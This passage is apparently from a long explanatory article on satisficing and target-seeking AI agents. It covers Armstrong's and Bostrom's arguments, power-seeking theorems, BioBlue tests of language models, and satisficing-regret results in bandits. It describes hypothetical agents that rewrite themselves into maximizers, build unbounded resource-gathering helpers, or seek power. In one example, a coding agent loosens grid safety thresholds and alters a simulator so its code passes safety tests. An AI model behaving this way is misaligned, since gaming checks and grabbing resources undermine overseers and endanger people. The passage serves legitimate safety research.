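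The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, not that the satisficer would choose it. Commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its level has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the level, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

One commenter gave an example of an agent with a modest target that does not use modest means. A satisficer with a level of 9 paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and it can refuse them to get 10 instead.

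| Strategy | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first prize that meets the level | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximize | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, the agent knows that it will accept the 9 if it wins, which leaves its average reward below the target level. Rewriting itself as a maximizer would bring the average up to 9, so it rewrites itself.

The trap depends on the agent judging each decision separately. If the agent could choose a whole plan before the toss and stick to it, it would plan to refuse the 9, without rewriting itself. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. That is true here because only the maximizing plan reaches 9, but when several plans reach the level, the agent can still choose among them by whatever rule its designers gave it.

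SatisfIA's planner also avoids the trap, because it rescales its target after each observation. Before the toss, its feasibility interval runs from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top. After a win, the interval runs from 9 to 10, so the target moves to 10 and the planner turns down the 9. It maximizes in this game only because the user asked for the highest average any agent can achieve.

### Two things called a satisficer

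Much of the discussion below Armstrong's post turned on the definition. A satisficer could care about either of these:

$$\min\big(\mathbb E[U],\,9\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E\big[\min(U,\,9)\big].$$

The formula on the left caps the average number of paperclips, and the one on the right caps how many paperclips count in each outcome. Consider a gamble that yields $10^{101}$ paperclips with probability $10^{-100}$ and otherwise nothing. Its average is 10, which satisfies an agent that caps the average. An agent that caps each outcome values the gamble at only $9\times10^{-100}$, so it would much rather make 9 paperclips for certain.

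Capping the value of each outcome removes the agent's reason to become a paperclip maximizer, since a maximizer would take the gamble. It also removes the reason to rewrite itself in the game show, because the agent counts 9 and 10 as equal and so values both strategies in the table at 8.5.

Armstrong accepted the distinction but replied that an agent that caps each outcome already maximizes a function with an upper limit. On this account, the other version of the satisficer tends to become a maximizer, and the remaining disagreement is about terminology. The terminology matters somewhat because maximizing a capped count leads to different behavior from maximizing the count itself.

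Another version of the argument, from the same discussion, doesn't require the agent to rewrite itself. An easy way to reach almost any level may be to build a helper that gathers resources as fast as it can. The original agent is then satisfied and stops, but the helper carries on. MIRI raised the same worry about agents that look for a good-enough option. This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about rewriting, because a billion paperclips also meets a goal of "at least 9 paperclips". One commenter replied that grabbing resources provokes opposition, so a satisficer might do better with small requests that people are likely to grant. That depends on how strong the opposition is, and a capable enough agent may have little to fear from it.

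### Adding an upper bound

In 2017 Armstrong described an agent that does not turn into a maximizer so easily. It keeps its expected utility between a lower bound $q$ and an upper bound $r$, so it is an aspiring agent with a target range. It generally won't make itself a maximizer of $U$, because a maximizer's expected utility might be above $r$.

In the example, the agent will see two random numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and then receive whichever one it picks. Always picking the higher number gives an average of 2/3, always picking the lower gives 1/3, and picking at random gives 1/2. Suppose the bounds lie just above and below 25/48, which is slightly more than 1/2. One policy that meets them is to take the higher number if both are above 1/2, and otherwise to pick at random:

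$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

(Armstrong mistakenly gives this policy's average as 19/48, which is lower than the average for picking at random.) This policy doesn't maximize any natural utility function. If the bounds lie around 2/3 instead, the agent has to maximize, because no other policy averages that much.

The result shows that such an agent *need not* become a maximizer, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. The agent could also meet the bounds around 25/48 by becoming a maximizer with probability 9/16 and a minimizer otherwise, which is the crude rule behind the climate lottery. The upper bound rules out a helper that is certain to make a billion paperclips, but not one that maximizes something other than paperclips.

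Armstrong had by then come to think that a satisficer's main problem is that its goal leaves its behavior undefined. An agent that only has to press a button within the next minute could just press it, or it could first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese. Both meet the goal, and an upper bound on button presses doesn't distinguish them. This is why SatisfIA relies heavily on safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet the target.

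### Counting the paperclips again

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent with an exact numerical target could still seek unlimited resources. Suppose an agent has to make exactly one million paperclips and has apparently done so. It can't rule out that it miscounted or that its memories are false. So it may always expect to do slightly better by checking again, and by building more equipment to check with, than by stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, gives the same example with ten paperclips.

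Whether an agent with a modest target uses modest means depends on how the designer writes the target. Suppose the agent believes there is a 99 percent chance that it has made ten good paperclips and a 1 percent chance that it has made nine. It can recount them and replace a bad one.

| Goal | Where the agent stands | Is a recount worth anything? |
|---|---|---|
| The highest possible chance of exactly ten | 99% | Yes, always |
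| The smallest expected squared distance from ten | 0.01 | Yes, but 0.01 at most |
| At least a 99.9999% chance of ten | Not met | Yes, until it gets there |
| At least a 95% chance of ten | Met | No |
| An average of exactly ten | 9.99 | No, but it has to correct the average |
| An average between 9.5 and 10.5 | Met | No |

Bostrom's argument works for the goal in the top row. The agent can always raise its chance of success a little closer to 100 percent, so it never finishes. Squared distance has the same weakness in a milder form. Because it favors predictable results, it excludes the climate lottery but also rewards the agent for removing the last bit of doubt.

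A designer can make the agent stop checking by adding a penalty for effort. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops when another recount would gain less than that. But the penalty then has to cover every way in which checking could do harm, so the designer again faces the problem of writing a complete objective.

If the target applies to the average, the agent gains nothing from extra certainty. An agent that needs an average of exactly ten paperclips can make up a small shortfall by adding an eleventh with probability 1 percent, then stop. It may still make repeated small corrections, because each new observation shifts its estimate slightly. Making the target a range instead of an exact number avoids these corrections too, as long as the shifts are small.

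Armstrong's and Bostrom's arguments therefore apply to different agents. If each outcome is capped, only Bostrom's argument applies, because the agent still gains from being surer that it has reached the cap. If the average only has to meet a minimum, only Armstrong's applies. Neither applies if the average has to fall within a range, but the agent can then use lotteries to meet its target. A designer who rules out lotteries by requiring a high probability of success should leave some slack in that probability.

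According to the discussion below Armstrong's post, an agent that must *keep* its expected result above a level might blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches that level, because its estimate can't fall if it gets no new information.

### Power-seeking without maximizing

These arguments concern particular goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an agent tends to do across many possible goals. By *power* they mean, roughly, the ability to reach a wide range of outcomes. Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that, for most reward functions, the best policy stays alive and keeps its options open. The 2022 paper extends this result to agents that don't maximize.

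The paper's running example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can get a cherry or an apple. There are six utility functions that assign 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, one value to each. A maximizer chooses death only in the two cases where death is worth 10, and survives in the other four. A minimizer also survives in four cases, because death has the lowest utility in only two.

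The table also includes another of their examples, a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. The agent with a target range of 4 to 6 is not one of their examples.

| Rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimize | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At least 3, at random | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The agent with a modest target has the same tendency as the maximizer. It looks for the outcome worth 5, which is more often a fruit than the ghost because there are two fruits.

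The general theorem requires three conditions:

- The agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.
- The larger set of options contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, meaning that $n$ different relabelings of the outcomes turn the smaller set into parts of the larger.
- These relabelings leave the full set of options unchanged.

Turner and Tadepalli consider all the ways of shuffling a utility function's values among the outcomes. They prove that, for any utility function, at least $n$ times as many of the shuffled functions make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller. In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2. It can be much larger in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can reach far more situations by leaving the first room than by staying in it.

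An agent with an exact target or a target range meets the theorem's condition on agents if it picks at random among the matching options. The other two conditions concern the environment, so they don't depend on the agent's rule. The theorem therefore applies to simple aspiring agents, and it still applies if the target is lowered.

The power-seeking theorem does not apply to an agent that also considers how it reaches its target. SatisfIA's planner, for example, can prefer actions that change little or leave the future predictable, and these preferences don't depend on expected utility. The theorem's version for quantilizers assumes a base distribution that treats all options alike, but Taylor proposed one based on what people do. If people rarely take the actions that gain power, such a quantilizer rarely takes them either. An agent outside the theorem's scope isn't necessarily modest,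 though, since a badly chosen safety criterion could favor power for every utility function.

The theorem is also weaker than its title may suggest. An agent that ignores its utility function and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random survives two times in three, and the theorem counts this as a tendency to seek power. The satisficer in the table survives equally often, averaged over the six functions. The theorem shows that choosing randomly among adequate options doesn't prevent power-seeking when most of those options involve gaining power. It gives no way to compare how strongly a maximizer and an agent with a low target would seek power. It also weights all shuffled utility functions equally, although designers don't choose goals at random.

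Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. They speculate that the tendency to seek power will grow as training algorithms become able to learn to reach more kinds of outcome. A weak algorithm never learns to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever reward it gets, so no reward can give it this tendency.

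### A theorem that does assume maximization

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. They conclude that, under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any such objective causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. That amount is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one turns out to be attainable. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

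In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. If the agent only had to match last year's number of outages, it would have no need to touch the thresholds, but if its target were half that number, loosening them might be the easiest way to meet it.

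The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and picks a policy with the highest expected proxy reward:

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\big[\hat r(O)\mid \pi\big],$$

where $O$ is the outcome and $\hat r$ the proxy. Some targets fit this description. The negative squared distance from a target is a function of the outcome, so an agent that minimizes it perfectly faces the same theorem as one that maximizes the return. An agent that only has to keep its average within a range does not, because it isn't maximizing anything.

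A reward with a ceiling is an intermediate case in which many outcomes share the highest score. The proof assumes that the agent chooses among these outcomes without regard to the policies that lead to them. But the model also assumes that simple or random behavior is safe. If a designer used that assumption to break ties in favor of doing little, the theorem would no longer apply.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right amount of optimization helps. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimized at some strength, does better than the best policy chosen without that information, provided that policies that look equally good without it sometimes differ in value. They limit the agent with a KL penalty instead of a target, and the theorem does not show how to find the right strength. They leave open whether their warning extends to systems that stop learning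 before deployment, as language models usually do, since these systems aren't explicitly maximizing anything while in use.

### Language models told to keep a level

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a set of tests for language models, offers some evidence on this. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple 100-step control tasks, with ten trials of each. In one task, the model has to hold a quantity near a target while random changes push it up or down. At each step, the model chooses how much to consume, which raises the quantity. If the quantity is too high, the model should consume nothing and wait. After every step, it receives a reward that falls when the quantity is too low or too high.

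Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often began well and then let one of them run away. These are three of the failed runs by GPT-4o mini:

| Run | First quantity at the end | Second quantity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | 3 above target | 131 above target |
| Trial 4 | 5 above target | 227 above target |
| Trial 6 | 3 above target | 10,978 above target |

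In trial 4, the model handled both quantities correctly for about 40 steps. In trial 6, it raised its consumption of the second quantity by 5 units almost every time it consumed any, from 15 to 325, while still making sensible corrections to the first. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a milder problem in one trial, where it consumed only 0 or 7 units at a time for a long stretch.

Two other tasks had no fixed target. In the first, each extra unit of either good added value, but less than the one before, so the best strategy was to balance the two goods. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first good at every step from the eleventh on, and finished with 1,076 of the first good and 154 of the second. An explicit hint to balance them helped, but some runs still failed. In the second task, the models harvested a food supply that grows back. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the supply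 to recover well, while GPT-4o mini took less than it could have.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that the two models tested usually don't recover once they start to fail, although some runs succeed to the end. The team published all its logs but no overall failure rates, so readers can't tell from the selected runs how often the failures happen. Both models are small and date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

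These failures resemble a runaway optimizer, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose say, but the models were not maximizing their reward, which got worse the further the quantity rose above its target. The steady steps of 5 in trial 6 look more like a model continuing a pattern in its own recent actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this among several explanations, along with a habit of maximizing that the models may have picked up in training. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract gives the copying of recent actions as its hypothesis and leaves open why this happens only with several objectives.

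The models stopped pursuing the modest target rather than finding a drastic way to meet it, so if copying is the cause, neither Armstrong's argument nor Bostrom's explains the runs. The models had also only read about the target in their instructions, so the results don't show what training toward a target would do. A one-line program could solve the two-quantity task by consuming whatever is missing and nothing when there is too much, which gives some support to SatisfIA's preference for hand-written decision rules.

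The tasks didn't strictly require the message history that the models may have copied from, so a developer could test whether removing it prevents the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose included it mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use long contexts. They plan to add a harvesting task with several objectives and a task with goods that are useful only together, like left and right shoes. Pihlakas has also built a set of small grid worlds on the same principles to compare language models with standard reinforcement learning agents, and results so far suggest that the two may share some of these weaknesses.

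## What is lost by stopping at a level

Suppose the reward is sound and the agent reaches its target without doing any damage. By stopping there, it gives up any higher reward it could have earned, a loss Pettit considered needless, but it saves the effort of searching further. Researchers can calculate both the loss and the saving in the *multi-armed bandit*, one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning.

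### Two ways to count the loss

A bandit has $K$ options, called arms, like a row of slot machines. In each round the agent picks an arm and receives a random reward. Arm $i$ has a fixed average reward $\mu_i$, which the agent has to learn by trying it. Every round spent on a poor arm costs something, and *ordinary regret* adds up these costs relative to the best arm's average, $\mu^*$:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^*-\mathbb E[\mu_{A_t}]\big),$$

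where $A_t$ is the arm picked in round $t$.

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, study *satisficing regret*, which counts only shortfalls below a level $S$:

$$R_T^S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(S-\mathbb E[\mu_{A_t}],\,0\big).$$

Any arm that averages at least $S$ costs nothing, and a surplus in one round can't make up for a shortfall in another.

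### Why a level lets the agent stop checking

Suppose two arms average 0.7 and 0.5 points, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The arm that looks worse may just have had an unlucky start, and an agent that wrongly abandons the better arm loses more reward the longer it runs. A maximizer therefore has to keep retrying the arm that looks worse, though less and less often. Over a large number of pulls $T$, an efficient maximizer tries the worse arm about $2\ln T/0.2^2=50\ln T$ times.

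An agent with a level of 0.6 can compare each arm with a fixed number instead. Michel and colleagues' simplest algorithm tries each arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average so far if that average is at least 0.6, and otherwise picks an arm at random. It can go wrong if the worse arm's average is too high or the better arm's is too low. The probability that an average based on $n$ tries is off by 0.1 or more in a given direction is at most $e^{-n(0.1)^2/2}$. These probabilities add up to less than 200 over all $n$, so the agent tries the worse arm at most $1+200+200=401$ times on average, however long it runs. Each of those tries falls 0.1 short of the level, so the satisficing regret never exceeds 40.1.

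| Rounds | Tries of the worse arm, maximizer (approximate) | Tries of the worse arm, level of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 690 | At most 401 |
| 1 billion | 1,040 | At most 401 |
| 1 trillion | 1,380 | At most 401 |

Part of this saving comes from the information the level provides, rather than from aiming lower. Only the better arm averages more than 0.6, so the agent can tell the two arms apart by comparing their averages with the level, and ordinary regret stays bounded as well.

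If the level is 0.4, both arms meet it and satisficing regret is always zero. But the agent may settle on the worse arm after an unlucky first try of the better one, and then lose 0.2 points in every round. Over a million rounds, it would lose about 200,000 points, compared with about 138 for the maximizer. Satisficing regret includes none of this loss, so a bounded satisficing regret doesn't mean that stopping at the level lost little reward.

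Researchers took some time to establish that satisficing regret can stay bounded. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) concluded that it can stay bounded if the agent may stop once it is confident enough. The published version also claimed that the regret must in general grow with the logarithm of time. Michel and colleagues found that the proof of that claim required the agent to identify every arm above the level, although identifying one is enough.

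*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) proves a bound on regret for the rule that Shinriki and colleagues later studied, which weights each arm's surplus over the level by its share of tries. The bound holds if the level lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best arms. Shinriki and colleagues explain why. Multiplying an arm's value by the total number of tries gives its accumulated surplus over the level, and each try of the arm changes this surplus by $r-S$, the reward minus the level. With a level of 0.6, each try adds 0.1 on average for the better arm and subtracts 0.1 for the worse one. An agent that keeps trying the worse arm therefore lowers that arm's value until the agent switches.

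### When time is short

In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider an agent with far more arms than it could try. Each arm gives a fixed reward, so one try is enough to learn it, and the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a million arms, an agent that has tried 1,000 has at most one chance in a thousand of having found the best. An agent that accepts the first arm with a reward of at least $1-\epsilon$ needs about $1/\epsilon$ tries, however many arms there are.

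Multiplying the reward in round $t$ by $\alpha^t$, with $\alpha$ slightly below 1, represents impatience. All future rounds together then count as much as $1/(1-\alpha)$ undiscounted ones, or 100 if $\alpha=0.99$. Thompson sampling, a popular method, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. With infinitely many arms, some untried arm is always better, so Thompson sampling never plays the same arm twice. It loses half a point per round on average, for a discounted total of $1/(2(1-\alpha))$.

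The satisficing agent loses at most $1/(2\epsilon)$ while searching, since each failed try costs about half a point. Once it settles, it loses $\epsilon/2$ per round on average. Its total loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon}+\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

which is smallest at $\epsilon=\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, where it equals $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$.

| $\alpha$ | Best level | Loss, satisficing | Loss, Thompson sampling |
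|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | At most 10 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | At most 100 | 5,000 |

A more patient agent should aim higher, because it has longer to benefit from a better arm.

The example counts against Thompson sampling more than against maximization. An agent that maximized its discounted reward would also stop at some level, like the seller in Simon's appendix. Russo and Van Roy's method is useful because it approximates this behavior without the full calculation. They also extend it to arms with noisy rewards.

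If an agent stops at a level and so always earns exactly $D$ less than the best arm, it loses $D/(1-\alpha)$ in total. With $D=0.1$, that is 10 points for the impatient agent and 1,000 for the patient one.

### Larger and less stable problems

The simple algorithm has trouble with arms that fall barely short. If an arm averages 0.599 and the level is 0.6, its contribution to the bound is at least 2,000. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this with an algorithm that works in rounds:

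1. Run an ordinary maximizing algorithm for a while.
2. Pick one of its past choices at random as a candidate.
3. Try the candidate many times.
4. Keep playing it as long as a cautious estimate of its average stays at or above the level. Otherwise start a new, longer round.

If the best of $K$ arms exceeds the level by a margin $\Delta$, the satisficing regret is roughly $K/\Delta$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Doubling the margin halves the regret. The margin matters more when the agent has to tune $d$ continuous settings and knows only that small changes have small effects. The regret then grows as $1/\Delta^{d+1}$, so with three settings, raising the level enough to halve the margin multiplies the regret by 16.

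Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, prove that satisficing regret can also stay under a bound that doesn't grow with time in tasks with many states, where actions affect what happens later. The bound grows with at least the square of the number of states, so it may be too large to be useful in practice. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) applies satisficing regret to choosing beams and data rates for wireless users.

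All these results assume that the arms never change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that a single unannounced change can make satisficing regret grow with $\ln T$ again, even if some arm always meets the level. The agent has to notice when its chosen arm drops below the level, but a test sensitive enough to detect the drop quickly also gives more false alarms over a long run. The regret can stay constant if one arm always meets the level and no arm that meets it later drops below it.

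The level still helps. With $L$ stable periods over $T$ rounds, satisficing regret grows as $L\ln T$, while the usual guarantee for keeping up with the best arm grows as $\sqrt{LT}$. For two periods and a million rounds, these are about 28 and 1,400, ignoring constants.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) adds limited resources. Suppose an arm gives 1 point and uses 1 unit of fuel, and the agent has fuel for only half the rounds. Playing this arm in every other round collects as much as possible, but it falls short of a level of 0.5 half the time. Tossing a coin each round to decide whether to play it has no satisficing regret, because the definition uses the average over the coin toss. A customer who needs service in every round would go without it about half the time under either policy. Random use can also make the fuel run out early, so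 the paper's algorithm keeps a reserve. It still achieves constant satisficing regret when the level is attainable.

### When no arm reaches the level

If the best arm averages 0.7 and the level is 1, satisficing regret grows by at least 0.3 per round whatever the agent does. The agent can still try to keep its ordinary regret low. Michel and colleagues' main algorithm, Sat-UCB, does this by adding a fallback:

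- If some arm's average so far meets the level, play such an arm.
- Otherwise, if an optimistic estimate of some arm's average meets it, pick at random among those arms.
- Otherwise, play the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, as a standard maximizer called UCB1 does.

The extra caution raises the bound in the two-arm example from 40.1 to 90.1. If no arm reaches the level, ordinary regret grows only logarithmically, as it does for UCB1.

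In a test on 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95, four arms met a target level of 0.8. At that level, UCB1 kept accumulating satisficing regret, while Sat-UCB eventually stopped accumulating it. At a level of 1, which no arm meets, Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1 because it explored more at random early on. A variant without the random step did better as the unattainable level got closer to the best arm's average of 0.95, but nobody has proved a constant regret bound for it.

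The fallback keeps an unrealistic level from wasting many tries. Without one, Shinriki and colleagues' agent kept wasting them for as long as it ran. However, the fallback also turns the satisficer into a maximizer, which is fine here but undesirable when the reward has flaws.

### A deep learning version

*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) extends the rule studied by Shinriki and colleagues to neural networks. Its method, RS², controls how a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the estimates $Q(s,a)$ by Q-learning, explores.

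The designer sets one target $G^*$ for the whole episode. The agent compares it with its average return $\bar G$ over 100 episodes and computes a level for each state:

$$S(s)=\beta\,G^*+(1-\beta)\max_a Q(s,a),\qquad \beta=\frac{G^*-\bar G}{G^*},$$

with $\beta$ kept between 0 and 1. If the target is 195 and the agent averages 39, $\beta$ is 0.8 and the level is usually well above every estimate. Once the average reaches 195, $\beta$ is 0 and the level equals the agent's own best estimate, so its favorite action counts as good enough.

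While every action falls short of the target, the agent favors those it has tried less often than their shortfalls would justify. It can't simply count tries, because it rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Instead, it keeps three typical states for each action and gives past tries more weight when the current state resembles those states.

Tsuboya and colleagues tested RS² on two tasks, averaging the results of 100 simulations. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, up to 200. The target was 195 points, the benchmark's threshold for success. In the Pyramid task, the agent moves down through six levels to one of 49 end states, only one of which gives a reward of 1, which was also the target. One baseline was a DQN that sometimes acts at random, and another also received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

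RS² outperformed both baselines in CartPole, improving especially fast in the early episodes. It also did better in the Pyramid task when the reward was hard to reach. In the exploration analysis for that task, RS² reached an average return of 0.8 by about episode 100,000, while the agent with the bonus needed about 200,000 episodes to reach a similar return. RS² searched widely for the first 50,000 episodes and then quickly narrowed its search. The baselines always took 10 percent of their actions at random in this task, so they could narrow their search less.

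These experiments show that a target can be a good signal for when to explore. They don't measure how much reward an agent loses by stopping short of the maximum, because both targets were at or near it. Tsuboya and colleagues also never varied the target, so their results don't show how sensitive RS² is to it. The formula suggests that a target far too high would be a problem. With a target of 400 in CartPole, $\beta$ could never fall below 0.5, and even an agent with a perfect score would act as if it still had much to improve.

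### The reward in these studies is correct

In all this work, a higher average reward is a better outcome, so the results don't test whether aiming at a target protects against a flawed reward. They do support Simon's reason for stopping, which is that search takes time and effort.

Three of these agents would offer little protection by design, because the level limits their exploration but not how much reward they take from what they have found. The simple algorithm plays the arm with the highest average once that average meets the level, and Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's agent follows the best policy in its learned model. RS² leaves the DQN's training unchanged, so its network still learns to maximize reward.

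Less exploration might still help by accident. Suppose one arm in 1,000 in Russo and Van Roy's example is an exploit that gives a reward of 1 but has no real value. An agent that takes the first arm with a reward of at least 0.9 ends up with an exploit about 1 percent of the time. Raising the level to 0.999 increases this to about 50 percent. The numbers are invented, and the benefit disappears if exploits are easy to find.

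### Where stopping is cheap and where it is expensive

An agent loses little by stopping when extra reward has little value. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a cloud service that has to answer 99 percent of requests within a time limit and retailers who aim to have products in stock 90 to 95 percent of the time. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner mention everyday tasks such as washing dishes or mowing the lawn, which people can do well in many ways, none of them clearly best. The agent also loses little if it will use its choice only briefly.

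Stopping at a target level loses the most value in open-ended work such as research, where one exceptional result can be worth more than many good ones and people may use it for decades. Suppose an agent can test up to 1,000 ideas but stops at the first one in the top tenth, which takes about ten tests. How much it loses by not testing the rest depends on how the ideas' values are distributed.

| Distribution of values | First idea in the top tenth, on average | Best of 1,000, on average |
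|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| A share $1/x^2$ of ideas is worth more than $x$ | 6.3 | 56 |

Running 990 further tests makes the result about 5 percent more valuable in the first case and almost nine times as valuable in the second. Research is probably closer to the second case. A target set too low is also harder to notice in research, because nobody knows what is attainable.

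This is the reverse of the case of heavy-tailed errors, where very high scores were mostly mistakes and a moderate target worked best. A developer can't tell a great discovery from a large error by the score alone, so aiming high makes more sense when someone can check the result independently, for example by repeating an experiment.
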